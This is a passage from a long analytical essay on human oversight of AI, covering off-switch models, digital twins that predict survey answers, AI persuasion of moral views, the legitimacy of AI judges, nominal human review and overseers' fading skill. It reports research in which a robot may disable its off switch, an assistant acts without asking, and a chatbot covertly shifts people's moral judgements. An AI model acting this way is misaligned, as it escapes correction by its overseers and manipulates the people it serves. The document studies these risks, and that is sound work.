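If the robot is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.7 and asking 9.9, so asking gains only 0.2. That gain disappears if the person makes mistakes. Someone who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time will occasionally allow a bad action, but will much more often block a good one:

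| | 70% sure, may lose 20 | 99% sure, may lose 20 | 99% sure, may lose 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Ask a person who is always right | 7 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ask a person who is wrong 5% of the time | 6.4 | 9.4 | 9.2 |

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the action is good, *g* the gain if it is, *l* the loss if it is not, and *e* how often the person errs. Asking beats acting when

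(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*l* > *p* *e* *g*.

The left side is the loss the person prevents, and the right side is the gain the person blocks by mistake. When the robot is 70% sure, asking is worthwhile even if the person errs almost 46% of the time. When it is 99% sure, asking is worthwhile only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. Asking can still be worthwhile for a confident robot, as the last column of the table shows, because a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh the person's mistakes.

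Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it thinks its action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain what the person wants defers only if the person never errs. Their example is that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A later version of the model, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), finds that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

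Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. They also note that their model is limited because the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. An AI that can read people's messages or simulate their answers would have such sources. Charlie had already warned that designers cannot count on AI staying ignorant about people to keep it open to correction.

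An AI that is uncertain what people value might still not ask them. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a client. The hotel's value to the client is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But if the assistant misheard one answer in twenty, asking would be worth only about 38.5, so it would book without asking. Neth adds that an AI designed to be especially careful about worst cases might also avoid asking, because it would give extra weight to the risk of a misleading answer.

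Better prediction does weaken the case for asking people as a way to get information, but the robot's confidence has to be justified. If it is 99% sure of a prediction that has only a 70% chance of being right, it will skip a question worth 6 points to save a fraction of a point. Even when the robot knows what people want, their input can still be useful because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, a person might know a fact about the world that would make the robot's well-meant plan disastrous.

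### How well AI predicts people's answers

The best evidence comes from *digital twins*, which are language models that receive extensive data about one person and answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. In a revision from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers:

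| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The widely quoted figure of 85% of people's own consistency comes from an earlier version of the study, which used an older model. Giving everybody the most common answer already achieves 75%, so 85% is further from replacing the person than it sounds. The gap between that simple guess and people's own consistency is about 20 percentage points. The interview closed half of it, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds.

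The twins did worse at predicting what people did when money was at stake. Participants played five economic games, including one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. An AI that learned people's values from what they say about themselves could therefore still mispredict what they would do. Several of the researchers have founded or taken stakes in companies that sell such simulations, but only after they had designed the study and collected the data.

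*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favorable result. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on the same people, covering subjects from politics to online privacy. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On a measure of how close the answers were, the twins scored 0.748, models given only demographic details scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

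Later studies have not overturned this. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) compared people with their digital twins in 12 psychology experiments. The twins sometimes reproduced an experiment's average effect well, but barely predicted which people reacted more strongly than others (median correlation 0.028). The highest correlation was 0.26, and even in that experiment the twins could add only as much precision as recruiting about 7% more people. Real answers from some participants could correct the twins' average error, but could not supply the information about individuals that the predictions lacked.

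*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) describes models that filled in a personality questionnaire after reading a person's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models often made people with very high or low scores look average. The models were old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so this mainly shows that a large amount of personal text isn't enough by itself.

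### Why 85% and 0.20 do not conflict

The two figures measure different things. Suppose 90 people out of 100 think it is wrong to read a partner's messages, and 10 do not. Twins that all gave the majority answer would be right for 90% of people, so they would score well on accuracy measures like the one behind the 85% figure. The correlation of 0.20 measures whether the twins can tell people apart on a given question, which these twins could not do because their answers would not show who the 10 are.

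The correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers can also be calculated in two ways. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier interview study compared each person with their twin across many questions. This easily gives high correlations, because almost everyone ranks things in roughly the same order. Peng and colleagues compared many people with their twins on one question at a time. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. The correlations across a person's answers were medium to large, while those for single questions were mostly below 0.30.

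The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that their participants' earlier answers often did not cover. In an earlier test that used well-known experiments and surveys, twins built from the same dataset were 88% as accurate at predicting people's answers as people were at repeating them.

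A committee's view as a group may matter more than each member's, and the twins seem better at predicting groups than individuals. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer was about as close to the true average as the average of a sample of ten people would be. But some of the twins' errors were systematic, unlike the random errors of a small sample. The twins rated hiring algorithms as more acceptable than people did, and targeted advertising as less intrusive. An AI that used such twins to predict whether people would approve of its plans might therefore get a more favourable answer than people would give.

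The twins were also too reasonable. They rarely refused a vaccine when Zhang and Ma gave them a standard question about accepting one. Refusal rates for five of the models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%, while about 45% of people typically refuse. Telling the models the date or describing recent events during the COVID-19 pandemic hardly changed how well they did, which is a bad sign for tracking values as they change.

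AI twins of individual people are getting better at answering like the person they represent rather than like a generic language model. Those built by Peng and colleagues answered more like the generic model. Park and colleagues, using Claude Opus 5.5 with both interviews and surveys, found 73% agreement with the real person and 64% with the generic model. But this improvement depends on asking people many questions first. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which tested twins of companies' finance chiefs, found that predictions worked best with a history of a person's past answers and poorly for people answering for the first time.

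### Where people are poor guides to their own values

AI cannot yet replace people's answers, but those answers are not fully reliable. Park and colleagues' participants changed about one answer in five when asked again two weeks later. Some of these changes come from carelessness or confusing wording. Others probably come from people who had no settled view, and so no fixed value that they or an AI could have known.

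People can also want things that will not make them happy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy, and he is doing nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but if he became a poet he would come to dislike that life. The assistant would encourage him if it served his current ambition, but not if it served the preferences he would have as a poet.

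Even if the assistant knew exactly how both lives would go, it would still have to decide whether ambition or contentment should count for more. The choice will shape the man's life, which is a reason to ask him regardless of how well he can forecast. The assistant could help him make an informed choice by telling him what it expects.

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that when people ask what they should do, they are asking something closer to how to keep their friends from harm than what they will decide. They can get the answer wrong, whereas if they were only asking what they will decide, any decision would be correct simply because they had made it. This is compatible with people being the source of human values, but it means an AI cannot make a plan good just by getting people to approve of it.

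### When AI shapes the answer

An AI that serves people's preferences may also change them. Carroll and colleagues show how this can happen without any intention to manipulate. In their example, Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories and would hate to see them in his news feed, so he rates each day they appear at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, and he then rates each day they appear at +100. If an AI maximises his satisfaction as he feels it at the time, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each later day, so its best policy over any period longer than two days is to convert him.

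Serving the preferences Bob had at the start would protect him here, but if he had begun as a believer, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories and might make it harder for him to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allows influence that people would not want or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

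An experiment suggests that AI can change moral judgements quickly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The participants then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and when it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 6.8. Conversations with a neutral chatbot had no such effect.

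The sample was small, and most participants were young adults in Hong Kong. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle by chance, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people did not notice the persuasion, but the evidence is indirect. People's views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently.

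Influence of this kind undermines both sides of the argument between Bridgers and Charlie. A committee whose members talk to the AI every day may come to endorse what the AI was already going to do. A perfectly accurate prediction of that committee's verdict could be just as compromised as the verdict itself. Overseers could guard against this by recording people's views before they use a system and later comparing their views with those of similar people who had not used it. A difference would show that the AI had changed people's minds, but not whether the change was for the worse, because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

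### When prediction could replace asking, and what consent adds

To show that its predictions could replace a committee's meetings, an AI would have to predict the committee's decisions correctly about as often as a second committee reached the same decisions. The AI's overseers would have to choose the test cases and include new problems, as well as proposals that the AI had picked because it predicted high approval for them. They would have to count errors about people with unusual views separately, because a good average can hide those errors, and the committees would have to deliberate without the AI's influence. The twin studies fall well short of this test because they mostly predict how individuals answer surveys, not what a group decides after discussion.

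If an AI passed the test, overseers could reasonably stop holding meetings that served only to collect information. They would still have to repeat the test with a sample of real meetings as new models arrived and opinions changed. If the AI failed only on new problems, they could keep holding meetings about those.

Some reasons for asking people what they value would remain even if AI could predict their answers perfectly. Pew Research Center, which runs opinion polls, accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that a core point of polling is to ask real people. Medical consent shows why asking can matter even when the answer is known. Suppose a surgeon is certain that a patient would agree to an operation. If the patient is awake and able to answer, the surgeon still wrongs her by operating without asking, because the surgeon's permission comes from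 her agreement. If she is unconscious and the operation can't wait, doctors may go by what she would have wanted, but only because they can't ask her.

Asking the patient, rather than predicting her answer, also lets her refuse for reasons the surgeon thinks are bad, agree on condition that a particular colleague operates, or change her mind on the way to the operating theatre. If people control an AI's off switch, they can also enforce a refusal, whereas a refusal that the AI merely predicts has an effect only if the AI chooses to respect it.

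None of this requires asking people about everything, which would exhaust them. Someone can agree in advance to let an assistant act on its predictions in small matters that are easy to undo, such as choosing groceries, and can withdraw that permission later. The assistant then has the person's actual consent to rely on prediction in those matters, but it would need to ask again before choosing a school for their children that way.

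## Whether legitimacy needs a human decision-maker

Courts, tax offices and benefits agencies bind people who never agreed to the particular decision and may object to it strongly. A defendant, for example, cannot refuse a trial the way a patient can refuse an operation. Since individual consent can't make such decisions acceptable, people look at who decides and how, and ask whether that decision-maker is legitimate.

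"Legitimacy" has two meanings. *Perceived legitimacy* is whether people accept a decision-maker as entitled to decide, which researchers can measure with surveys and experiments. The other meaning, used in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, is whether the decision-maker really is entitled to decide, which is a question of justification. People may accept a dictator who has no right to rule, or distrust a scrupulous court without good reason. Evidence that people prefer human judges, or that they would tolerate an AI judge, therefore does not establish whether they are owed a human one.

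Both meanings matter for oversight. People obey the law partly because they see it as fair, according to research cited in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), so a public that rejects an AI's decisions as unfair may not comply with them. But if people accept an AI's decisions too easily, nobody will challenge its mistakes.

### Consent and representation

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI to decide who gets disability payments. One complaint is that nobody gave the AI that power. In a democracy, citizens elect a legislature, which passes laws that give officials the power to make such decisions, but the AI has no place in this chain.

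Voters don't choose agency officials directly. A legislature creates an office, sets rules for it and lets an agency fill it. The legislature could also pass a law that gives the same work to an AI. Citizens would then have authorised the AI exactly as much as the official it replaced.

This reply works only if the law meets some conditions. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that new kinds of power over people are generally permissible only if the proper authority holds the power and uses legitimate procedures. He also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that both conditions hold. A law that authorised a secret system, or one too complicated for anybody outside the agency to follow, would not meet the publicity requirement. Voters must also be able to take the power back,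 which is difficult once the agency has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a claim.

### Answerability

Some legal philosophers value a trial for more than its result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication is distinctive because the person whose case it is takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. They also quote Jeremy Waldron, who holds that legal procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. On Fuller's account, a machine that could not respond to reasons could not adjudicate. That looked like a serious obstacle in 2022, but language models now often change their conclusions when given a good argument, although a follower of Fuller could deny that they understand it.

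Better software does less to meet Tasioulas's demand that a judge answer for a ruling to the person it affects. But human judges often meet this demand badly, because they can conceal their reasons or be mistaken about them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also quote, points out that nobody can reliably check human judges for racial bias by giving them the same case again with only the defendant's race changed. Researchers can run that test on an AI as often as they like.

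Researchers would learn a lot about the system from the test, but a woman who has lost her disability payment would still have no one to argue with. She needs a person who can explain the refusal, listen to her reply and change the decision. That person doesn't have to be the one who made the first decision. If the AI decides 10,000 claims a year and 3% of claimants ask for a hearing, officials have 300 cases to hear properly instead of 10,000 to review briefly. Tasioulas might want more than this from a court.

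### Equal standing

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that whoever judges a defendant should be someone who could face the same process. A juror who sends a neighbour to prison, for example, knows that another jury could one day do the same to her. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. They regard this reversibility as part of what makes judgement a form of self-rule, and as one of the best reasons for keeping criminal juries.

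In later work, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that role-reversibility is a reason to keep some judgement human even if machines produce better results in every way. They add that role-reversibility helps judges show mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For example, human judges may treat defendants more carefully because they can imagine being defendants themselves. If designers could make an AI treat defendants carefully in some other way, role-reversibility might be necessary only for human judges.

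Automation could even make people more equal. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that replacing official discretion with automated systems reduces the domination of some people by others. A claimant who only has to satisfy a fixed rule is no longer in the power of a moody clerk. But automating the clerks moves much of their discretion to whoever configures the system, so the claimant may end up in the power of one distant engineer instead of many local clerks.

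Courts do not consistently follow the ideal of role-reversal. Immigration judges, as citizens, cannot face deportation themselves, yet few people think that this alone makes their rulings illegitimate. The ideal is more convincing for criminal trials, because almost anyone could face criminal charges.

### In every decision, or only over the rules

The three arguments have different consequences for how many decisions people must make themselves:

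| Argument | What people are entitled to | Is a person needed in every decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and representation | The power to make the rules, see whether the system follows them, and withdraw its authority | No |
| Answerability | Someone who can explain a decision and change it | No, if anyone can get a hearing |
| Equal standing | A judge who could be in their position | Yes, where the argument applies |

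For most public decisions, people need control of the rules and a way to reach a human official. An agency could have a person sign every refusal and still meet neither requirement if it kept the system's rules secret and gave claimants no hearing. The case for a human in each decision is strongest for criminal verdicts and sentences, where the state does the most harm to the people it punishes and where mercy matters most. Even there, the case depends on accepting that role-reversibility has value in itself.

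### Why a hired reviewer lacks the claim that a stakeholder has

Suppose the benefits agency employs a reviewer to approve the AI's refusals. Her authority comes from her job. If the AI becomes better than she is at finding errors, the agency can move her to other work without wronging any claimant, as long as the claims get an equally good check. But a claimant has to live with the result, so she can still object if the agency excludes her from the process, however accurate the AI becomes.

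Employing a reviewer therefore doesn't give the claimant a say, because the reviewer works for the agency and may never meet her. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 53% of American adults similarly said they had little or no say over whether a healthcare provider used AI in their care, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used* (2026) adds that many would like more say. Almost three quarters thought it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI. A hospital could pay a doctor to check every AI result without giving patients more say or telling them that AI was used.

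Stakeholders such as disability claimants, their carers and the taxpayers who fund the payments may want different rules. Each has a claim to take part in settling the rules, in person or through representatives, but none can expect to win every time.

### Experiments on AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested how fair people think AI judges are. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man named John. In one version he sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, in another he asked for bail after police found marijuana in his car, and in the third he awaited sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed the facts. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.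 In March 2021 they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. These are the average changes in their ratings:

| Change to the procedure | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

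In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised perceived fairness by 0.582 points, almost exactly as much as using an algorithm lowered it. An algorithm that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But hearings and clear reasoning raised the ratings of humans and algorithms by similar amounts, so a human judge who offered both would seem fairer than the algorithm.

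The gap did not differ significantly between the refund, the bail decision and the sentence, which is surprising if people think that only a human can judge guilt and remorse. For the bail story, the researchers estimated that beliefs about the decision-maker's accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and beliefs about whether John had a chance to voice his arguments for only 2.0%. The estimates assume that no hidden trait affected both a participant's beliefs and their fairness ratings, which nobody can check. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the preference for human judges is a belief that human judges do the job better, and evidence could change that belief.

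A statement from the court may not be enough, though. The bail story already described both the judge and the algorithm as able to predict risks very accurately, but participants apparently did not fully believe this about the algorithm.

Reasons help most when they concern the individual case. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested several ways of giving reasons on 4,250 people in three public decision-making scenarios. Reasons that were specific enough to the person largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human decisions. Language models can easily write such reasons, which is an advantage over overworked officials who send everyone the same letter. However, participants could not tell whether the reasons they read had produced the decision, which was Tasioulas's worry about explanations that a machine composes afterwards.

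### Which disputes people would leave to AI

Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable an AI judge would be in 46 different disputes, then repeated the test with another 596. The disputes fell into two groups, those about personal relationships and those about institutions and procedures. People strongly preferred a human judge for the first group. They were more willing to accept AI for the second, though they still preferred a human in most of these disputes. Participants' expectations of AI were the strongest predictor of acceptance, accounting for about a quarter of the variation.

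This seems to conflict with the American finding that the type of case made no difference, but the American experiments did not include the kind of dispute for which Japanese participants most wanted a human. John Smith's opponents were a retailer and the state, never a former spouse or a neighbour. The two studies also asked different questions, since a person can think an AI's procedure fair and still find it unacceptable for an AI to decide who gets custody of a child.

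### A signature is enough to win acceptance

Most governments would start by having an AI make recommendations and a person make the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in two experiments with 7,651 participants, again using sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation.

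Human review completely removed the gap between human and robot courts among white and conservative participants, but only partly removed it among Black liberals. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Tinbergen Institute, 2025), an earlier account of the research covering more than 4,800 observations, also reports that the gap was smaller among Black participants to begin with. One possible explanation is that people who have less confidence in human judges find a human judge's approval less reassuring, but the experiments did not test this.

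*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, found a similar result. Its 264 participants rated decisions made by a human and an AI together about as fair as those made by a human alone, and rated decisions made by an AI alone as less fair.

These results give little reason to expect that public opinion will force organisations to take oversight seriously. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues use the term *human-washing* for the danger that nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If the benefits AI wrongly refuses 500 people a year and the agency's reviewer approves every refusal, all 500 errors remain, but the public may consider the procedure as fair as one run by people. Giving the reviewer more time would barely increase public acceptance.

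A nominal reviewer could make matters worse. Suppose the AI wrongly refused 500 people, and 30% of them would appeal if they thought a machine had decided, but only 20% would if they thought a person had. If every appeal succeeded, the reviewer's signature would reduce the number of corrected errors from 150 to 100. The experiments measured opinions about a fictional defendant, not appeals, so nobody knows whether this happens. An agency could find out by truthfully telling some claimants how long its reviewer had spent on their case, then comparing their appeal rate with that of the other claimants.

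### Who takes the blame

The reviewer's signature also makes it easier to blame her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

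Suppose the agency's reviewer has to approve 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves her two minutes for each. One refusal is a terrible mistake, and a newspaper takes up the case. Her name is on the decision, but the file doesn't mention the manager who set her quota or the company that adjusted the AI to refuse more claims. She had the formal power to stop the refusal, so an inquiry can truthfully report that a person approved it.

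Some experimental evidence suggests that people distribute blame like this. A study by Awad and colleagues, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite, found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. This can be fair when the driver had a real chance to prevent the accident. The reviewer had a much smaller chance, and punishing her would not give her successor more time.

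Misplaced blame also weakens the argument from answerability. Someone is supposed to answer for a decision so that the claimant can get an explanation and a remedy. A reviewer who never learned why the AI refused the claim cannot explain the refusal, and one who risks her job by missing the quota will seldom offer a remedy. The people who controlled the outcome would have to be held responsible, including those who chose the system and decided how long a review should take.

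### What the public wants

Opinion polls show widespread demand for human review. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey that asked 3,488 American adults about eight healthcare tasks. When the task was translating for a patient, 26% were open to AI working alone, 52% wanted a human to do a final review, and 12% wanted AI to have no part in it. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions. Similarly few supported AI diagnosing patients without review. Overall, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable.

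Expectations about health outcomes do not fully explain why people rejected AI, since 37% expected AI to improve patients' health and 36% expected AI to worsen it. About half thought it would damage the relationship between patients and doctors. Wealthier people were more open to AI, with 86% of upper-income people accepting some use of it for prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income people. Poorer patients could be the first to get AI care if it is the cheap option, but they are the least willing to accept it.

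It is unclear from the survey what respondents thought "final review" would involve, but most probably imagined a doctor who looks at the scan and can disagree with the AI. The court experiments suggest that many would be just as satisfied with much less, so the polls are a poor guide to how thorough a review should be. They are better evidence that an organisation would meet resistance if it removed people altogether.

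Acceptance of AI in decision-making fell in Switzerland after the launch of ChatGPT. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people there in early 2022, before the launch, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023 about seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases. The timing fits the arrival of chatbots, but surveys at two dates cannot show that chatbots caused the change.

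More recent American polls also show a decline. According to HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026), a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre found 42% open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make healthcare more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. In the Pew survey, 45% of adults under 30 expected AI to worsen patients' health, up from 29% in 2022. But 42% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to improve patients' health, up 8 points from 2022.

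### Whether losers accept the decision

*Losers' consent*, a term from political science, is whether people who did not get what they wanted still accept the outcome. It is a better test of a procedure's legitimacy than winners' acceptance, because winners rarely complain. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent in *AI and Collective Decisions*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 181 paid participants and three questions about work, including the minimum wage and whether employers should consider race and gender in hiring.

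An AI interviewed people for about 45 minutes about their lives and views, using a method adapted from Park and colleagues' work on digital twins. A language model then used the interviews to predict how strongly each person would support a proposal. Some participants saw a chart that placed everyone by predicted support. They could click on a person's figure to read about their experiences and hear clips of their voice, and the system directed them to three people with different positions. They then saw the majority's decision. All participants faced decisions that went against what they had said they wanted.

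Participants who used the chart rated the process as more legitimate and trusted it more. They also understood other people's views better and thought them more rational. The chart did not consistently make people more curious about one another or more willing to talk, and it sometimes drew attention to how divided they were.

The experiment suggests that people want human involvement partly because it puts them in contact with others who have a stake. AI did the interviewing and the predicting, but the voices belonged to real people, and participants could hear why someone they disagreed with felt as they did. Nobody lost wages or a job because of these decisions, which made them easier to accept. Fulay and colleagues also did not compare human and AI decision-makers. An experiment that compared them, with real money at stake, would show whether hearing from other stakeholders can make up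 for the absence of a human judge.

### How long this advantage will last

The advantage of a human decision-maker depends on attitudes and law, so it does not end just because AI becomes more accurate, as Susskind noted of the moral limits to automation. Accuracy still matters indirectly, because doubts about AI's accuracy seem to explain a good part of why people see human decisions as fairer. If people saw AI get bail decisions right for years, their preference for human judges would probably shrink but not disappear.

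The recent decline in acceptance may not last either. Ravi Tripathi, the chief informatics officer at Ohio State's medical centre, considers the decline a normal part of the hype cycle for a new technology. People who have grown up asking an AI for advice might find it natural to accept its rulings, although the youngest adults are now among the most pessimistic.

Courts change slowly, which protects the human role for now. Stern (2024), a judge of the Court of Appeal of New South Wales, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that most jurisdictions hold strongly that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decision-making, "at least for the present". The same courts are keen to use AI to improve access to justice and reduce administrative work. A government with a long backlog of cases could pass a law within months letting an AI rule on small claims, without any technical breakthrough.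 Humans will probably keep authority over prison sentences for decades, but they may keep it over routine administrative decisions for only a few years. People's entitlement to control the rules has no such time limit, though they could fail to use it.

Researchers could repeat the John Smith experiments every year with the same wording to see whether attitudes are weakening. Behaviour would be more informative than ratings. A small-claims court could let people choose between an AI ruling tomorrow and a human ruling in six months, and record how many chose the AI. It could then offer everyone who lost before the AI a free rehearing by a human judge. If hardly any of them wanted one, human judges would have lost much of their special acceptance in such cases.

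The court would still need to check why people had declined a human rehearing. Some would be satisfied with the ruling, but others might have given up or not understood the offer. Judges could rehear a random sample of the cases in which the loser did not ask for a rehearing. If they overturned many of those rulings, the low demand would suggest that people were accepting decisions they should have challenged.

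## Whether overseeing AI wears down human skill

Enough time and real authority help a reviewer only if she can still tell a good decision from a bad one. She learned this by making such decisions herself, and she makes fewer of them once an AI does most of the work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents therefore damages the abilities that oversight requires. In one recent experiment, most doctors working with a failing AI did not notice the failure. Whether experts lose skill is much less certain, because researchers dispute the best-known study and a larger trial found no lasting loss.

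### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from automated industrial plants to explain how automation wears down operators' skills. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. But the operator no longer runs the plant from day to day, so manual skills fade and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall.

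An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing back and forth. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time just watching may handle the plant like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsiness. Operators usually have to step in only when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when they most need their skill.

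Operators also lose their sense of what the plant is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its current state, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

Watching a machine is hard too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

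The problem may get worse with the next generation of overseers. The first people to oversee an automated plant used to run it themselves, but their successors will never have done so. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for that experience, because people understand and remember little of what they have not practised.

Not all of this applies to AI. Someone has to keep an aircraft flying if the autopilot fails, but Bainbridge notes that a process can shut itself down if that is easy and cheap. An overseer who can halt an AI agent has to notice the fault but does not need the skill to finish the agent's work quickly.

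### Lost skill, falling attention and habitual approval

An overseer might approve faulty work for any of three reasons:

| Effect | What has changed | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The overseer cannot find the fault, even when rested and looking for it | Have them check faulty work without AI |
| Falling attention | The overseer could find the fault but has stopped looking closely | Compare the faults they find early and late in a shift |
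| Habitual approval | The overseer expects the work to be fine and approves by default | Hide known faults in their ordinary work, and see if they find more when warned |

The difference matters because a short break may restore someone's attention, but a lost skill could take months of practice to recover. Few studies separate the three effects.

### Doctors who did not notice a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. Forty-eight people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

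The researchers told participants at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. But they had edited its advice so that it was right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

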